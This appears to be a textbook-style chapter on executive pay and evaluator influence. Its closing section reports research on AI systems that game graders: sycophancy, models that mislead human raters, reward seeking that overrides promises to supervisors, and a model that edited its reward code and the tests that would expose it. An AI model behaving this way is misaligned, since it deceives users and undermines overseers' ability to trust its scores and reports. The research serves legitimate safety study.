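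Pay for luck also fits the matching model. A high oil price makes every oil company more valuable, so they compete harder for the same executives. But if competition sets pay, pay should also fall when the oil price falls, whereas an executive with influence over the board might keep the gains and avoid the losses. In 2006 Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn reported this asymmetry, and many researchers took it as a sign of influence.

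Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, re-examined it with data on US chief executives from 1992 to 2014. They treated the part of a company's share return that industry and market returns could predict as luck, and the rest as skill. They then estimated an equation of the form

change in pay = b × luck + c × luck (only when luck is bad) + other factors.

A negative c means that bad luck lowers pay by less than equally good luck raises it. If b is $10,000 for each percentage point of return and c is −$6,000, ten points of good luck would raise pay by $100,000, while ten points of bad luck would lower it by only $40,000.

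This test requires at least 17 choices, such as which measure of pay to use and how to define an industry. Daniel and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations, and fewer than 3 per cent gave a reliably negative c, no more than chance would produce. They found no asymmetry at poorly governed companies either, including those with many co-opted directors. They reproduced the earlier result, but it did not hold in data from 2002 to 2014 and disappeared after small changes in method. They concluded that if executives extract too much pay, they do not do it this way, but they did not conclude that pay was well designed.

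Ordinary pay for luck is still hard to explain under the efficient contracting view, because boards could easily have reduced it. In 2001, only about 5 per cent of the 250 largest US companies used options that removed some of the gains from a rising market. By 2012, however, 70 per cent of the 750 largest granted equity that depended on performance targets, and about half of those judged performance partly against other companies.

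### What private equity owners change

Private equity firms buy whole companies and control their boards, so they have the power and the motive to stop overpaying. If weak boards had been paying executives too much, we would expect the new owners to cut pay.

In *CEO contract design*, Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach (2013) followed 20 US companies that private equity firms bought between 2005 and 2007. These companies still had to publish executives' pay because they had publicly traded debt. The new owners did not reduce salaries, bonuses or perks, and they raised target bonuses. They based bonuses less on reported earnings and qualitative judgments and more on cash flow, and they made much of the equity vest only if the company met set targets. According to an earlier version of the study, chief executives dismissed after the buyouts forfeited their unvested equity, which was a change, but kept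 their cash severance.

This is some of the best evidence that public companies were not simply overpaying, and it also suggests their contracts had been too lenient. But 20 companies is a small sample, and the same money on stricter terms is worth less to an executive, so the owners may in effect have cut pay. The owners also had to hire in the same market as everyone else, so if other boards were overpaying, even a careful owner would have had to pay the inflated price.

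Gao and Li found in 2015, by contrast, that chief executives at other private companies earned 30 per cent less than those at public companies of similar size in the same industry. However, the private companies gave their executives much less equity, so those executives bore less risk and would have needed less pay to compensate for it.

### Chief executives hired from outside

Critics of the managerial power view, such as Kevin Murphy, pointed out that influence should matter less in the first contract of a chief executive hired from another company, who has not chosen or befriended any of the directors. At the 500 largest US companies, the share of new chief executives who came from outside rose from 15 per cent in the 1970s to 27 per cent in the 1990s and 32 per cent in the 2000s. Pay soared even as more chief executives were negotiating with boards they had not shaped.

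Bebchuk and Fried replied that these negotiations are not at arm's length either. Directors know the candidate will soon have a say in their reappointment and sit beside them at meetings. A generous contract costs them almost nothing personally, while a breakdown in the talks would embarrass them and force them to restart the search. High pay for outsiders is therefore compatible with both views, so this test distinguishes between them less well than it first appears to.

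Supporters of the competition explanation link the rise in outside hiring to a growing demand for general management skills, which executives can take to another employer. Chief executives with broad experience earn more, but Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter judged the difference too small to explain the overall rise in pay, and executives' backgrounds may have changed too slowly to explain it. They also report that fewer than 3 per cent of new S&P 500 chief executives came directly from the top job at another company, which is hard to reconcile with a market in which companies constantly bid for one another's leaders.

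### Seventy years of executive pay

Neither view explains the longest record of executive pay well. *Executive Compensation: A New View from a Long-Term Perspective* (Frydman and Saks, 2010) tracks the pay of top executives at large US companies from 1936 to 2005. After inflation, pay fell sharply during the Second World War and then grew by less than 1 per cent a year from the early 1950s to the mid-1970s. By the end of the 1990s it was growing by more than 10 per cent a year.

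Companies also grew during the decades when pay was flat, so under the matching model pay should have risen too. But the ratio of pay to company value in the 1950s and 1960s was only 40 per cent of its 1936 level. Gabaix and Landier accept that their model does not fit this period without changes. They suggest that the supply of capable managers may have grown, that unions or social norms may have held pay down, or that companies trained their own leaders instead of bidding for other companies' leaders.

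Frydman and Saks thought the history of executive pay was also a problem for explanations based on influence. Executives presumably had influence in the 1950s too, yet their pay hardly moved. Since the 1970s, pay has risen even though boards have added outside directors, institutions have come to own more of the shares, and chief executives have lost their jobs more often. Bebchuk and Fried answer that executives' power need not have grown. They argue that when shareholders and regulators pressed for more pay in shares and options in the 1990s, executives used their existing influence to get the options without giving up cash. This explains the 1990s better than the sharp rise in pay that began in the mid-1970s.

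### Why evidence of influence does not give its share of pay

Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter concluded in their survey that no single view explains all the evidence, and that taxes, accounting rules and regulation also matter. They thought efficient contracting could explain more than its critics allow, including the large rise in pay since the 1970s. Gabaix also helped to write the matching model, so the survey is not a neutral summary of opinion. However, Bebchuk and Fried, too, present their view as an addition to efficient contracting rather than a complete replacement for it.

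To measure how much of an executive's pay comes from influence, researchers would need to know what she would have earned without it. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million, of which $500,000 comes from a well-timed option grant. If rival companies would have paid her $10 million anyway, the board may have lowered her salary to offset the grant, and influence explains the form of her pay but none of the total. If they would have paid her $7 million, influence explains $3 million, most of which didn't come from the timing of the grant. Researchers studying option timing would find $500,000 in both cases.

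Comparing companies with strong and weak boards does not separate influence from competition, because overpayment spreads. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if a tenth of companies wanted to pay twice as much as others of their size, competition would double pay at every company. Well-governed companies would then pay inflated salaries too, and a researcher who compared other companies with them would find hardly any influence. The result depends on the model, but Boone and Paz's evidence that raises spread through peer groups lends it some support.

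Influence and competition can also affect the same contract. In the example of the two companies, A gains from hiring the better candidate at any premium between $5 million and $50 million. Competition from B sets the lower figure, and influence over A's board could determine where in that range her premium falls. In Gabaix and Landier's model, companies and candidates are so numerous and closely matched that the range shrinks to nothing. Since chief executives rarely move directly between companies, the range may be wide in practice.

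Even a precise estimate of the share of pay due to influence would leave out much of the cost to shareholders. At the 500 largest US companies, chief executives' pay came to about 0.5 per cent of earnings between 1992 and 2003. Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter argued that badly designed incentives can easily destroy far more value than that. At a company earning $2 billion, the chief executive's pay would be about $10 million. A bad acquisition, made to lift the share price before the executive sells shares, could cost many times as much.

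## Whether shareholder votes and pay disclosure reduced executive influence

A board that is too friendly with its chief executive is unlikely to correct itself, so lawmakers have tried to help shareholders watch the board. Disclosure rules require companies to report what executives earn and why, and say-on-pay votes let shareholders object. But companies write these reports themselves, and an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little time to study any one executive's pay.

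### How often shareholders object

Britain introduced the first compulsory annual vote on executive pay at the end of 2002. US companies began holding similar votes in 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act. Both votes are advisory, so a board that loses can still pay what it planned.

Some countries also have binding votes. Since 2013, British shareholders have voted at least every three years on a policy for future pay, and the company cannot pay its directors outside the approved policy. Swiss shareholders vote on the total amount that top management may receive. Even a binding vote leaves the compensation committee some discretion. If the policy allows a bonus of up to twice the chief executive's salary, the committee still chooses the targets.

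US shareholders rarely object to executive pay when they vote on it. Average support across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 companies, was 92 per cent in 2026, according to *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. In the S&P 500, 22 companies got less than 70 per cent support, and five of them lost the vote. The consulting firm Mercer put the failure rate at 1.1 per cent. *2026 Say-on-Pay Results* (Maister and Sparling, 2026) found that all five companies that lost had made an unusually large equity grant.

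Many investors take advice from firms such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which reviews pay packages and recommends how to vote. Pay proposals that ISS supported in 2026 won 94.4 per cent of votes on average, and those it opposed won 73.5 per cent. The gap probably overstates ISS's influence, because it opposes packages that many shareholders would dislike anyway.

High approval rates in shareholder votes on executive pay may mean that the votes do little to restrain most boards, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes ending the votes at most companies. But boards may also win approval because they drop unpopular pay terms before the meeting, in which case the prospect of a vote has restrained them.

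### What boards changed to win votes

The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline lost one of the first British votes in May 2003, with 50.7 per cent voting against its pay report. Shareholders disliked the severance terms, under which the chief executive would receive about £22 million if dismissed, and "retesting", which gave executives extra years to meet a target they had missed. The company cut the severance terms from two years' salary and bonus to one and ended retesting for future grants. It also began to judge its performance against other global drug makers instead of the largest British companies.

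*Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2009) examined the 30 British companies that faced the most opposition in the first year of say-on-pay votes, and 30 that faced little. After the vote, many in the first group removed generous severance terms and the retesting of missed performance targets, and opposition fell sharply the following year. Some in the second group had made similar changes before the vote, as we would expect if boards were trying to avoid a defeat.

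In a larger sample, Ferri and Maber found no change in the level or growth of chief executives' pay, but pay became more sensitive to poor performance. This sensitivity increased most at companies that had faced strong opposition or had paid more than their size and results would predict. It did not increase at companies on London's Alternative Investment Market, which did not have to hold the vote. This makes a general shift in British pay a less likely explanation, though the comparison is imperfect because that market is for smaller, growing companies.

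Another British study, *Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*, found only limited evidence that the votes changed the level or design of pay on average. Both results could be right. Suppose companies pay £3 million in a normal year and £2.8 million after a bad one, and the vote lowers pay after a bad year to £2.2 million. If one company in ten has a bad year, average pay falls by 2 per cent, from £2.98 million to £2.92 million. A study of average pay could easily miss this, even though the pay cut after a bad year has grown from £200,000 to £800,000.

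Less is known about binding votes. *Is say on pay working?*, a study of large and medium-sized British companies from 2009 to 2017, found that pay followed performance more closely after the binding vote began. Companies that had faced strong opposition also changed their practices. Boards were also responding to the financial crisis in those years, which may account for part of the change.

US boards also respond to poor vote results. They nearly always arrange talks with shareholders the following season, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). The SEC cites a 2013 study by Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and David Oesch, in which more than half of companies that did badly in the vote after a negative recommendation consulted investors and changed their pay plans.

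Directors have a personal reason to care about advisory votes on executive pay. Mary Elizabeth Badgett and colleagues found in 2022 that when shareholder support was low, the company's directors were more likely to lose their seats on its board and on others. Agreeing to unpopular pay can therefore damage a director's career, as can opposing the chief executive.

### Pay levels, penalties for failure and company value

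Studies of say-on-pay can seem to disagree because they measure different outcomes. A vote can tie pay more closely to performance without lowering it, and it can raise a company's value without changing pay much.

Ricardo Correa and Ugur Lel (2016) compared companies in 38 countries before and after say-on-pay laws. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe's *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance* (2016) uses shareholder proposals asking US companies to adopt say-on-pay votes. Between 2006 and 2008, activists led by a union pension fund put such proposals to more than 150 companies. A company where 51 per cent of votes favour a proposal should be much like one where 49 per cent do, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of passing the proposal well.

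Peter Iliev and Svetla Vitanova (2019) studied the introduction of compulsory votes in the United States, where the SEC gave smaller companies two extra years to comply. The table compares their results with Ferri and Maber's.

| Study | Level of pay | Link to performance | Company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferri and Maber | No change | Stronger after poor results | Rose where penalties for failure were weak |
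| Correa and Lel | Grew more slowly | Stronger | Higher where the chief executive took a smaller share of top managers' pay |
| Cuñat and colleagues | Little change | Little change in pay structure | Rose by 5% |
| Iliev and Vitanova | Higher with the vote | More pay depended on performance | Investors reacted badly to the exemption |

The value result for Britain comes from a study whose final version is summarized in *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri 2012). The study measured how share prices reacted to the government's announcement of the law, which largely surprised investors.

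A 5 per cent gain in value is too large to come from lower pay. At a company worth $2 billion, it amounts to $100 million. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, that is what shareholders would gain if the chief executive and every successor gave up pay of $10 million a year. Cuñat and colleagues also found that long-term profitability improved. They suggested that the vote acts as a regular vote of confidence, which puts pressure on the chief executive to run the company better.

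Their estimate may not apply to a typical company, because activists chose the targets and the method uses only close votes. The benefit also seems to vary between companies. Jie Cai and Ralph Walkling (2011) found that when the US House of Representatives passed a say-on-pay bill in 2007, share prices rose at companies with unusually high pay or a weak link between pay and performance. They concluded that the votes could reduce the value of other companies.

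The votes may have worked even though Iliev and Vitanova found that pay rose, because executives could have received more in return for bearing more risk. An executive who gives up $1 million of salary for a bonus that pays $2.4 million half the time earns $200,000 more on average, but with less certainty. Less favourably, boards may have used performance pay to win approval for a larger total. Still, the market reacted poorly to the exemption, which suggests that investors expected the votes to help them.

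### How companies try to persuade voters

When shareholders vote on pay, executives and boards can try to influence them too. In 2023, Heidi Packard, Andrea Pawliczek and Nicole Skinner found that companies wrote more about their performance in the compensation discussion and analysis when pay was high relative to results. This pattern grew stronger after say-on-pay votes became compulsory. The same companies did not write more about performance in their general reports to investors, so they were probably trying to justify the pay.

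Kelly Brunarski, Colin Campbell and Yvette Harman found in 2015 that overpaid executives who received low support in votes on pay responded by raising dividends, reducing debt and investing more. These changes improved neither later votes nor company value. The excess pay of substantially overpaid executives rose regardless of the vote's outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that votes restrain the worst cases, although Ferri and Maber's British results support that idea. The two studies may differ because British boards consulted their main investors more closely. Ferri thought such consultation might determine how well the votes worked in the United States.

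Shareholders also vote on golden parachutes, the payments executives receive if their company is taken over. Albert Choi, Andrew Lund and Robert Schonlau found in 2020 that boards that changed these payments just before a vote tended to increase them. The vote comes late in the takeover process, when shareholders may not want to endanger a profitable sale over a comparatively small payment.

### Why publishing the peer lists did not improve them

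The two-day reporting rule made it difficult to backdate stock options, but disclosure does less to prevent a company from choosing a peer group that justifies high pay, because the company can publish the list and still defend each choice.

Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, tested whether companies chose more neutral peers once they had to name them. The SEC issued the requirement in August 2006, but most companies had already picked that year's peers by March, so the first published lists mostly reflect choices boards made before they knew shareholders would see them. The study followed 763 large and medium-sized companies over that year and the next three.

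The bias towards highly paid peers did not shrink and, if anything, grew. Companies added peers that paid more and dropped ones that paid less, so the growth did not come only from larger raises at existing peers. The bias increased most at companies with weak supervision, such as those with large boards, directors who sat on many other boards, or few institutional shareholders. It did not increase where institutions owned more of the shares.

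Shareholder complaints did not help. Companies that received them had more biased peer lists than other companies both before and after the rule. Faulkender and Yang also checked whether boards biased their lists to reward better executives, but a more biased list did not predict higher share returns.

Publication did not remove the bias, but the cause of its later increase is uncertain. The rule applied to every company at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison, and the financial crisis fell in the middle of the study period. Some boards may also have chosen cautiously in early 2006 because the SEC had proposed the rule that January. If so, part of the later increase was a return to normal once boards saw that nobody was enforcing neutral choices.

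### How published pay can push pay up

Shareholders can use disclosed pay to spot an overpaid executive, but an underpaid executive can also use it to ask for a raise. Suppose three similar companies pay their chief executives $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, and each uses the other two as its peer group. If each board moves pay halfway towards the median of its peers every year, the three executives earn $9.5 million, $10 million and $10.5 million after one year, and the average is still $10 million.

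If no board will cut its chief executive's pay, the first chief executive's pay still rises to $9.5 million, but the third's stays at $12 million. The next year, the second chief executive is also below the median and gets a raise. If this continues, all three will end up earning close to $12 million. Economists call this a ratchet because pay can move up but not down.

The earliest US evidence fits this pattern. Alexandre Mas (2016) studied the 1934 law that first made public companies disclose executive pay. According to Jochem and colleagues, he found that pay became more equal because the lowest-paid executives got raises, while the highest pay did not fall. Faulkender and Yang cite a 2001 study by Tod Perry and Marc Zenner that found large pay increases after new disclosure rules in 1993. A tax law change at about the same time also encouraged companies to offer more performance pay,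 so disclosure may explain only part of the rise. Brandon Gipper (2021) also linked the expanded disclosure rules of 2006 to higher pay.

Pay can also rise after disclosure without any ratchet. Hermalin and Weisbach argued in 2012 that an executive under closer supervision has a less pleasant job and may want more money to accept it. In a model by Rachel Hayes and Scott Schaefer (2009), a company pays more to convince investors that its chief executive is talented. That motive may explain another of Faulkender and Yang's results. Before the rule, companies with new chief executives had much less biased lists than others, but three years later they had more biased ones. A new chief executive has no record at the company, so a list of highly paid peers may signal confidence.

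Disclosure does not always raise pay, and it may restrain pay when the people who object can put pressure on the company. A rule the SEC adopted in 2015 requires companies to report the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the median employee. Mei Cheng and Yuan Zhang found in 2024 that companies with high ratios relative to their peers reduced them, while those with low ratios increased them. The reductions were larger where employees had more bargaining power.

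### Companies that name each other as peers

Disclosure and voting have also made peer lists more alike. Companies increasingly name each other as peers. In data on more than 5,000 US companies from 2002 to 2018, Jochem and colleagues found that pay varied less in groups of companies where this was more common. Companies in such a group may already be similar, so the correlation alone does not show that naming each other narrowed the differences in pay.

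Better evidence comes from companies that had a reason to change their peer lists. In the two years after a weak say-on-pay result, companies and their peers became more likely to name each other. The same happened at companies whose performance fell just below the threshold at which ISS, a proxy adviser, examines pay more closely. ISS mainly compares companies of similar size in the same industry, so a board that copies this method can easily defend its list.

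Such lists are harder to pad with giant companies, but they also give boards less independent evidence of what an executive is worth. If every company in a group pays too much, each company's list will make its own pay look normal.

Jochem and colleagues also found that companies took fewer risks when they and their peers named each other. A chief executive has less to gain from outstanding results when the best-paid rival earns only slightly more. The effect on shareholders depends on whether executives were previously taking too much risk or too little.

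### The SEC's proposals to cut votes and disclosure

In May 2026, the SEC proposed ending mandatory say-on-pay votes at about 81 per cent of public companies. The exemption would cover companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $2 billion, and every newly listed company for at least five years. Morrison & Foerster (2026) calculated that the companies that would remain subject to the full rules account for about 93.5 per cent of total public float.

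Under the SEC's proposal, exempt companies would report on three executives instead of five. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* (2026) explains that they could also omit the compensation discussion and analysis, where companies name the peers they compare pay with. They would still publish the chief executive's pay, so other companies could still use that figure to justify raises, but an exempt company's own shareholders could no longer check the comparison behind it.

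A second proposal, dated 13 November 2026, would change the disclosure rules themselves. Most companies would report on only two executives. They would have to report perks such as personal flights only if these totalled at least $150,000 per executive, up from $10,000 now, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). A chief executive could receive $90,000 of flights, $40,000 of home security and $15,000 of club fees without the company disclosing them to shareholders. These perks are small compared with $10 million in pay, but Bebchuk and Fried's camouflage argument implies that executives will prefer pay that outsiders cannot see.

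Neither proposal was in force in early December 2026. The SEC stopped taking comments on the first in July and was still accepting them on the second. According to Morrison Foerster, if the SEC adopts the second in 2027, companies whose financial year is the calendar year will have to follow the new rules starting with their 2029 proxy statements.

Davis Polk does not list the table of options granted shortly before important news among the disclosures that exempt companies could stop making. But the table covers only the executives a company has to name, so reducing the number of named executives from five to two would remove the others' grants from the table, even if the SEC does not change the timing rule.

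Companies complain mainly about cost and complexity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) argues that the rules have grown so complicated that they often fail to give investors a clear picture. The SEC adds that shareholders may know less than the compensation committee, and that fear of criticism can lead boards to make poor pay decisions. Naming fewer executives may save companies little, however, because they would still have to identify the next three highest-paid officers for tax purposes.

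Investors told the SEC that they broadly supported the existing rules but agreed that the documents are repetitive and make it hard to follow an equity award from grant to payout. The November proposal would add a table that tracks each award until the executive receives or loses it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the proposal would remove information investors use to judge whether chief executives are overpaid (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supported simpler categories of company but opposed the May proposal as drafted. He argued that Congress intended the lighter rules to help new companies temporarily, and that the proposal would make them permanent for most.

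Without say-on-pay, shareholders could protest by voting against the directors on the compensation committee, as they often did before 2011. Kesner and Weinstein (2026), in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*, suggest that some boards may keep the vote to avoid such protests. Voting against a director is a cruder protest, because it may remove someone who is otherwise doing a good job. Shareholders may also lose the ability to submit proposals, which is how activists first asked for say-on-pay. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (September 2026), the SEC proposed to withdraw the federal rule on these proposals and leave the matter to state law and each company's own rules.

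Iliev and Vitanova's study is the closest test of the May proposal because it also concerned an exemption for smaller companies. Investors disliked that exemption. Smaller companies have shown stronger signs of biased peer lists and well-timed option grants. Some exempt companies would probably continue to hold votes voluntarily, but the boards most likely to lose would have the most reason to stop holding them.

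## How AI systems come to influence the people and programs that grade them

An AI system isn't paid, so it lacks the financial motive that leads chief executives to influence their evaluators. It can still come to influence its graders in two ways. Training can strengthen whatever behaviour happened to score well, even if the system has no aim of scoring well. Or the system can work out what its grader will reward and act accordingly. The two may lead to similar behaviour while the grader stays the same, but a system that reasons about graders may also try to influence one it hasn't encountered before.

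### What takes the place of pay

The developer or user is the principal, and most systems meet several evaluators.

| Stage | Evaluator | What the judgment changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human raters, reward models, automatic tests | The system's weights, and so its later behaviour |
| Testing before release | The developer's own testers or outside ones | Whether the developer releases the system, restricts it or trains it further |
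| Use | Users, monitoring programs, people who must approve the work | Whether the work goes ahead |

A bonus gives Ruth a reason to settle more claims, but she remains the same person. A training score changes the system itself.

Something closer to pay may be possible for AI assistants that work for one user over months. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposed that such an assistant could earn computing time, memory and permission to use tools by doing good work that someone has checked. In a test with 240 runs, motivating language in prompts had no detectable effect on success, but allocating more resources to hard tasks raised success on the hardest group from 60 to 100 per cent. The extra resources would have helped anyway, so the result does not show that the assistants worked harder to earn them.

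### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward to an employment contract, because both leave gaps. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. An employee would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot guided only by its reward would knock the vase over. They concluded that AI systems would need some way to draw on human norms, since no developer could write them all into a reward.

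In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson responded to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which systems trained on imperfect measures gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson doubted that agency problems would make AI catastrophic. He pointed out that the large economic literature on principals and agents does not show that principals lose more when their agents are cleverer. People regularly hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do.

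Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and replied that economists had rarely studied agents much more capable than their principals. In most models, the agent knows some facts that the principal does not, but the principal understands what the agent could do, and a court enforces the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought the literature neither supported nor refuted Christiano's scenario. They thought extended models might help estimate how much AI agents could gain at their principals' expense, but would be of little use in predicting whether those agents would cause a disaster.

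Another difference is where the agent's preferences come from. An employer has to take Ruth's preferences as they are and pay her enough to accept the job and its risks, whereas a developer shapes an AI system's preferences through training and doesn't need its consent. If training produced a system that wanted exactly what its principal wanted, the conflict of interest behind the economic models would disappear. But training relies on scores that the system may be able to influence. An inflated score for Ruth costs the company one undeserved bonus, while an inflated score in training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever earned it.

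Developers can also copy a system, test it thousands of times in the same situation and retrain it. In the signal-jamming model, an employer learns about a worker's ability slowly, from a few noisy signals. A developer can collect a thousand signals in an afternoon, which removes most of the noise but not a bias that affects every test, such as would arise if the system behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

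### How training can reward influence that nobody intended

In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model flatters the user in 1 per cent of its answers, and raters score those answers half a point higher than the others. If β is 0.1, training will raise the share of flattering answers to 60 per cent. If β is 0.5, the share will rise only to 2.7 per cent. The calculation is the same whether or not the model knows that raters exist.

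Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a model's improvement in training is of this kind. They trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built from the same two families. They then estimated the real quality of the answers with two larger reward models and calculated

unearned share = 1 − rise in quality / rise in score.

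If the score rises by 1 unit and quality by 0.4, the unearned share is 60 per cent. In the experiment, the unearned share ranged from 41 to 66 per cent, depending on the combination of model and grader.

The models learned different habits from different graders. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither reward model checked whether the answers were true. The table shows how the models answered questions about books, laws and towns that do not exist, and about ordinary facts.

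| Model | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen trained with the Qwen grader | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen trained with the Llama grader | 17% | 67% |
| Llama before this training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama trained with the Qwen grader | 100% | 10% |
| Llama trained with the Llama grader | 30% | 98% |

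Wang and colleagues compared overrated answers with others of equal quality and found that formatting, summaries and disclaimers set the overrated ones apart. They found no text addressed to the grader, so the models apparently gained unearned points without any attempt at persuasion.

Average quality levelled off during training but hardly fell, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the inflated scores did little damage. But some results fell far more than the average. The Llama model trained with the Llama grader, for example, answered only 2 per cent of the ordinary factual questions correctly, down from 35 per cent. The quality scores also came from reward models, which agreed with separate AI judges on about 86 per cent of comparisons.

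### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained with reward does not automatically come to seek reward. He imagined a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that just led to that action, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learned of the button, it would have no particular reason to press it, because training had never strengthened any computations about pressing it.

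Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that human raters make predictable mistakes. They may, for example, score a failed project that looks successful above an honest report of failure. She expected more capable systems to exploit these mistakes. A system that can predict when honesty will lower its score can outscore one that is always honest, so training will favour it.

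The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two motives for such behaviour in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A system might value high scores for their own sake, or seek them to avoid retraining and so protect some other goal. Both kinds of system would behave well while the grader rewarded good behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart from one that wants to do what its developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate reward seeking from good intentions. The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, accepted Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without thinking about reward. They counted a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

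In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Like the experiment with Chinese civil servants, this one changed what the agents believed about their evaluator but kept the work the same.

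The researchers used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. When two of those others conflicted, its choices changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The saved versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

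Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so thinking about the grader had apparently been helping it to score.

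Turner's own reasoning helps explain these results. Programming tasks often come with visible tests, and a model that thinks about how to pass them will often succeed. Training then strengthens thoughts about the tests, just as it strengthened the robot's thoughts about rubbish. This kind of training can make models take account of the grader even if reward does not become their goal. The experiments cannot show which of Carlsmith's two motives is at work.

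### Pleasing users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with and flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI made the changes at the same time and did not base it on a controlled test.

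OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly looked good. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The user trial could not reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. Users give a thumbs-up when an answer pleases them, often before they know whether the advice was any good.

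In an experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models factual questions while suggesting a wrong answer. Their reward models scored agreement with the wrong answer about the same as disagreement, although the better measure of quality rated agreement much lower. The models being trained were already sycophantic, and training hardly changed this. A grader that cannot recognise sycophancy may therefore leave it unchanged, while one that prefers it, as ChatGPT's users apparently did, makes it worse.

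### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

A well-argued mistake is harder for users to notice than flattery, especially when they are in a hurry. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge computer programs or answers to questions about long texts. The researchers knew which were right, and compared people's judgments of the models' output from before and after training on human feedback.

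Training made people more likely to approve the models' work but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 points for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but after training they defended wrong answers by inventing or selectively citing evidence and by arguing more consistently. Their faulty programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the simple checks that people tried.

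Unlike the evaluator in the signal-jamming model, these people could not discount the influence correctly, because they did not know how training had changed the answers and had little time to check them. The models are now very old, and people with more time would have caught more of the errors. The experiment is still useful because it distinguishes answers that look right from answers that are right, which raters' approval alone cannot do.

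Developers have since relied heavily on automatic tests for mathematics and programming. A persuasive explanation has no effect on a program that only checks whether the code works. But many tasks have no such test, and AI reviewers can be as open to persuasion as people. In *Inter-Agent Influence* by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), every model instructed to influence an AI overseer changed some of the overseer's decisions from rejection to approval.

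### Changing the score itself

An AI system graded by an automatic test may be able to exploit or alter the test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on a series of tasks where it could gain reward dishonestly, beginning with flattery and moving on to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the program that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

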